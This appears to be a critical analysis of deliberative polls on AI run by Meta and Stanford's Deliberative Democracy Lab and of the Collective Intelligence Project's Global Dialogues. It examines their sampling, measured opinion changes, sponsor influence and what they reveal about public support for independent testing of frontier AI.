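Meta sponsors deliberative polls called Community Forums and runs them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The first forum on AI took place in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on 28 and 29 October 2023. The results appear in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024).

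YouGov first interviewed 16,344 people, about 4,000 in each country, drawn from its opt-in panels rather than a random sample. Of these, 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the other 1,502 as a control group. 1,545 people attended, and 1,108 members of the control group completed the second survey.

Participants met in small groups by video. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet people to talk and intervened when someone was rude. It also led each group through 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, with arguments for and against. The groups then agreed on questions for the experts.

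One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service, even without telling them. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support), the average rating among Brazilian participants fell from 5.08 to 4.02. In the control group it rose from 5.75 to 5.85. The estimated effect of the forum is the first change minus the second:

(4.02 − 5.08) − (5.85 − 5.75) = −1.16

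Researchers call this a difference in differences. It assumes that without the forum, both groups would have changed by the same amount.

Some of these shifts are much smaller after subtracting the change in the control group. American participants' ratings of the same proposal fell by 0.97 points, but the American control group's fell by 0.37, so more than a third of the shift happened without any deliberation. German participants also turned against chatbots that seem as human as possible without users being told, lowering their ratings by 0.69 points. The German control group's ratings fell by 0.50, so the remaining difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

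Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 proposals. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant results per country. They found 7 in Brazil, 8 in Germany, 11 in Spain and 4 in the US. The forum therefore changed some opinions but had no detectable effect on most.

The organisers reply that an opinion left unchanged after a weekend of hearing counterarguments is also a considered judgement. That's fair, but someone who paid no attention would also keep the same opinion. Participants did learn a little. The share who knew what kind of data large language models (the systems behind chatbots) are trained on rose from between 13% and 28%, depending on the country, to between 21% and 41% after the forum.

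### Did the countries move closer together?

If people in different countries disagree about AI mainly because they know too little, learning about it should bring their views closer together. The table shows the share in favour of each statement before and after the 2023 forum. The last column shows the gap between the countries with the highest and lowest shares, calculated from the published figures.

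| Statement | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact | 78→82% | 56→61% | 66→75% | 50→54% | 28→27 |
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if users aren't told | 42→30% | 34→25% | 45→38% | 44→34% | 11→13 |
| Chatbots should use them if users are told and can delete them | 77→83% | 78→81% | 75→88% | 67→78% | 11→10 |
| Chatbots should say they are bots in every reply | 28→27% | 20→12% | 22→6% | 34→19% | 14→21 |
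| Chatbots should draw on international organisations, even against local views | 70→62% | 65→63% | 47→55% | 52→55% | 23→8 |

On the first four statements, all four publics moved in the same direction, but the gap between them barely shrank or even grew. On the last, Brazilians became less favourable and Spaniards became more favourable, and both changes were significant after allowing for the control group.

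The gap narrowed on 16 of the 23 proposals on chatbots' sources, use of personal data, predictability and reminders that they are bots. It widened on 6 and stayed the same on one. The median change was a small narrowing of 2 points.

Part of the narrowing between countries comes from undecided people making up their minds. On a proposal that chatbots meant to provide information should give consistent, predictable answers, the gap in support between the highest and lowest country fell from 8 points to 1. But 14% of Germans and 4% of Brazilians had answered "don't know" at first, and afterwards both figures were 3% or 4%. Among people with an opinion, the gap fell only from about 6 points to 3.

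Views of AI differed more between countries after a later forum than before it. In October 2024, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. In South Africa, the share of people who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose only from 63% before the forum to 64% after it. In the other four countries, it rose by 8 to 12 points, to between 83% and 89%. The gap between the highest and lowest country therefore grew from 15 points to 25 (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

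Differences within countries didn't reliably shrink either. In Brazil, the gap between men and women on whether chatbots should be humanlike grew from 7 to 14 points. Chang and colleagues report that in Spain, wide gaps between men and women mostly narrowed while small ones mostly grew. Random variation in people's answers could easily produce this pattern, because an unusually wide gap in one survey tends to be narrower in the next.

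### Did people want stricter rules?

Participants in the 2023 forum became stricter about what chatbots might do without users' knowledge and more relaxed about what users know about and control. In Germany, support for letting informed users treat chatbots however they like, including as romantic partners, rose by 0.6 points relative to the control group. Fewer people wanted every reply to remind users that they were talking to a bot, while more wanted a reminder at sign-up or every few questions.

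The question closest to regulation came up at a forum on AI glasses in November 2025, with 319 participants in the US. (According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*, a parallel forum in India had 250.) The American participants considered who should decide how people may use AI glasses in public:

| Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| People decide for themselves, based on social norms | 59→68% | 19→18% |
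| Governments decide | 32→39% | 49→46% |
| Companies decide | 23→24% | 59→63% |
| There should be no rules | 36→24% | 48→65% |

Opposition to having no rules grew by 17 points, but most people didn't turn to the government instead. Support for government rules rose by 7 points, while "don't know" answers to that proposal fell by 7, and the average rating hardly changed. Participants doubted the government's motives and competence, and wondered how it could enforce such rules. Support for letting workplaces and schools decide for themselves rose from 63% to 80%.

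In the same month, Stanford held a forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the project. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that participants supported using agents for repetitive or lower-risk tasks and were cautious about complex medical and financial ones. They were more open to agents acting on their own if the user had to give final approval. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

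Final approval by the user is a form of human oversight, but it is a weak substitute for testing. It works only if the user can recognise a bad decision, and an agent with a hidden flaw could harm other people even if its user approves every step.

### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs Global Dialogues in many more countries, but these are repeated surveys with some discussion rather than deliberative polls. According to the project's *Global Dialogues*, participants come from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and spend 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, an online discussion platform. That is less time than participants had in Meta's 2023 forum, which lasted a weekend.

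The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports six rounds of Global Dialogues in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries. It says that the dialogues, unlike ordinary polls, bring out considered judgements after people have faced trade-offs and disagreement. An hour may well be enough for someone to notice a drawback they had missed, but it leaves little time to learn how anyone would test a frontier system, let alone to question experts about it.

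The main advantage of the Collective Intelligence Project's approach is its lower cost. The project's *2024 Annual Report* puts an in-person deliberative poll at $1 million to $2 million and says its first pilot was 10 to 100 times cheaper than traditional methods. That pilot had 1,200 participants in 68 countries, or about 18 per country. Even with a random sample, the margin of error for a sample that size would be about 23 percentage points, so the results can't show how countries differ.

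The way organisers summarise answers can also make people seem to agree more than they do. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes a process on Remesh that uses bridging-based ranking, which favours statements that appeal to people on different sides. Global Dialogues also use bridging. Suppose 90% of one group and 40% of another group of the same size support statement A, while 60% of each support statement B. A is more popular overall (65% to 60%), but bridging would rank B first. This is useful for drafting a policy that most people can accept, but the resulting statements don't show that people agree about AI in general, because the method selects them for their broad appeal.

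### Who attended, and who chose the questions

Only about a third of the people YouGov interviewed for the 2023 forum were interested, and 39% of those invited took part. If the organisers had invited everyone who was interested and turnout had been the same, about 13% of those interviewed would have attended. Chang and colleagues say the weighted results generalise to each country's population. But weighting can't correct for differences, beyond the characteristics used in the weights, between people who will spend a weekend discussing chatbots and people who won't.

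The control group's members had also said they were interested, so comparing them with participants shows only how the forum affected volunteers, who may be unusually willing to change their minds.

Before the forum, German participants and the German control group gave significantly different ratings to 13 of 36 proposals, compared with three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the US. A likely reason is that only 40% of invited Germans took part, while 81% of the German control group completed its second survey. Chang and colleagues say that the differences were small and that both groups were on the same side of each question. That makes the differences less worrying, but the two groups might still have changed in different ways without the forum.

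The sponsor's influence is clearest in the choice of questions. Meta selected the four countries, and the proposals were about product design. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, one of the two main questions in 2024 was "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" This wording presupposes that they should, so someone who thought an outside body should test agents before anyone used them would have found it hard to say so in response.

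Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) says the company's forums were meant to collect public feedback alongside advice from experts and others, so questions about Meta's own design choices make sense. The industry-wide forum had more sponsors but a similar agenda. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* says the forum would gather feedback on questions "the AI industry is considering".

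Briefings can also steer people's opinions. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all ten national samples for which Stanford reports it, from 2023 to 2025. MediaPost's trade-press commentary *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* suggested that the advertising industry and AI companies could benefit from teaching consumers about the technology, including through ad campaigns. A company that hopes for such a benefit has a reason to sponsor more forums.

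As safeguards, the organisers cite the advisory committee that vetted the 2023 briefing and the experts' competing views. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* says that academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the industry-wide forum's briefing for balance and accuracy.

Some results also suggest that the 2023 briefing was not advertising. Agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose from 57% to 69% in the US and from 53% to 64% in Spain. Participants also turned against the use of their conversations without their knowledge, a practice that might have been useful to Meta. Experience with chatbots could explain some of the optimism, since the share who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points in each country between the two surveys.

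The briefing could still have had a milder slant. The control group received no briefing, so comparing against it can't show whether a different briefing would have moved people in another direction. Organisers could test this by giving randomly chosen groups briefings by different authors, such as an AI company and a consumer organisation, and comparing the results.

### From chatbots to frontier testing

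These forums provide little evidence about whether informed people would support independent testing of frontier AI. Most people can imagine being annoyed by a chatbot that keeps announcing it is a bot, but it's much harder to judge whether a test would reveal that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, or how long a company should wait for the result. The forums also treated people mostly as users, who can often protect themselves by changing a setting, while frontier testing is meant to protect people who may never use the system.

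Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 deliberative poll on Colorado's Consumer AI Act, with 202 participants from across the United States, 52 from Colorado, and control groups. Participants discussed the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use AI in areas such as healthcare and housing. The poll left out generative AI, the kind that most frontier developers build, because the Act covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions.

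The preference for safeguards people can see might extend to frontier AI. If so, deliberation would raise support for published test results and perhaps for independent testers. But deliberation could lower support for mandatory testing once participants weighed the drawbacks.

In a more direct study, researchers could ask random samples in several countries Deltapoll's question about independent experts, before and after a weekend of deliberation. The briefing would have to cover the limits and costs of testing. At least one country should not be a rich democracy, and the sponsor shouldn't be a company whose products would need to pass the tests.
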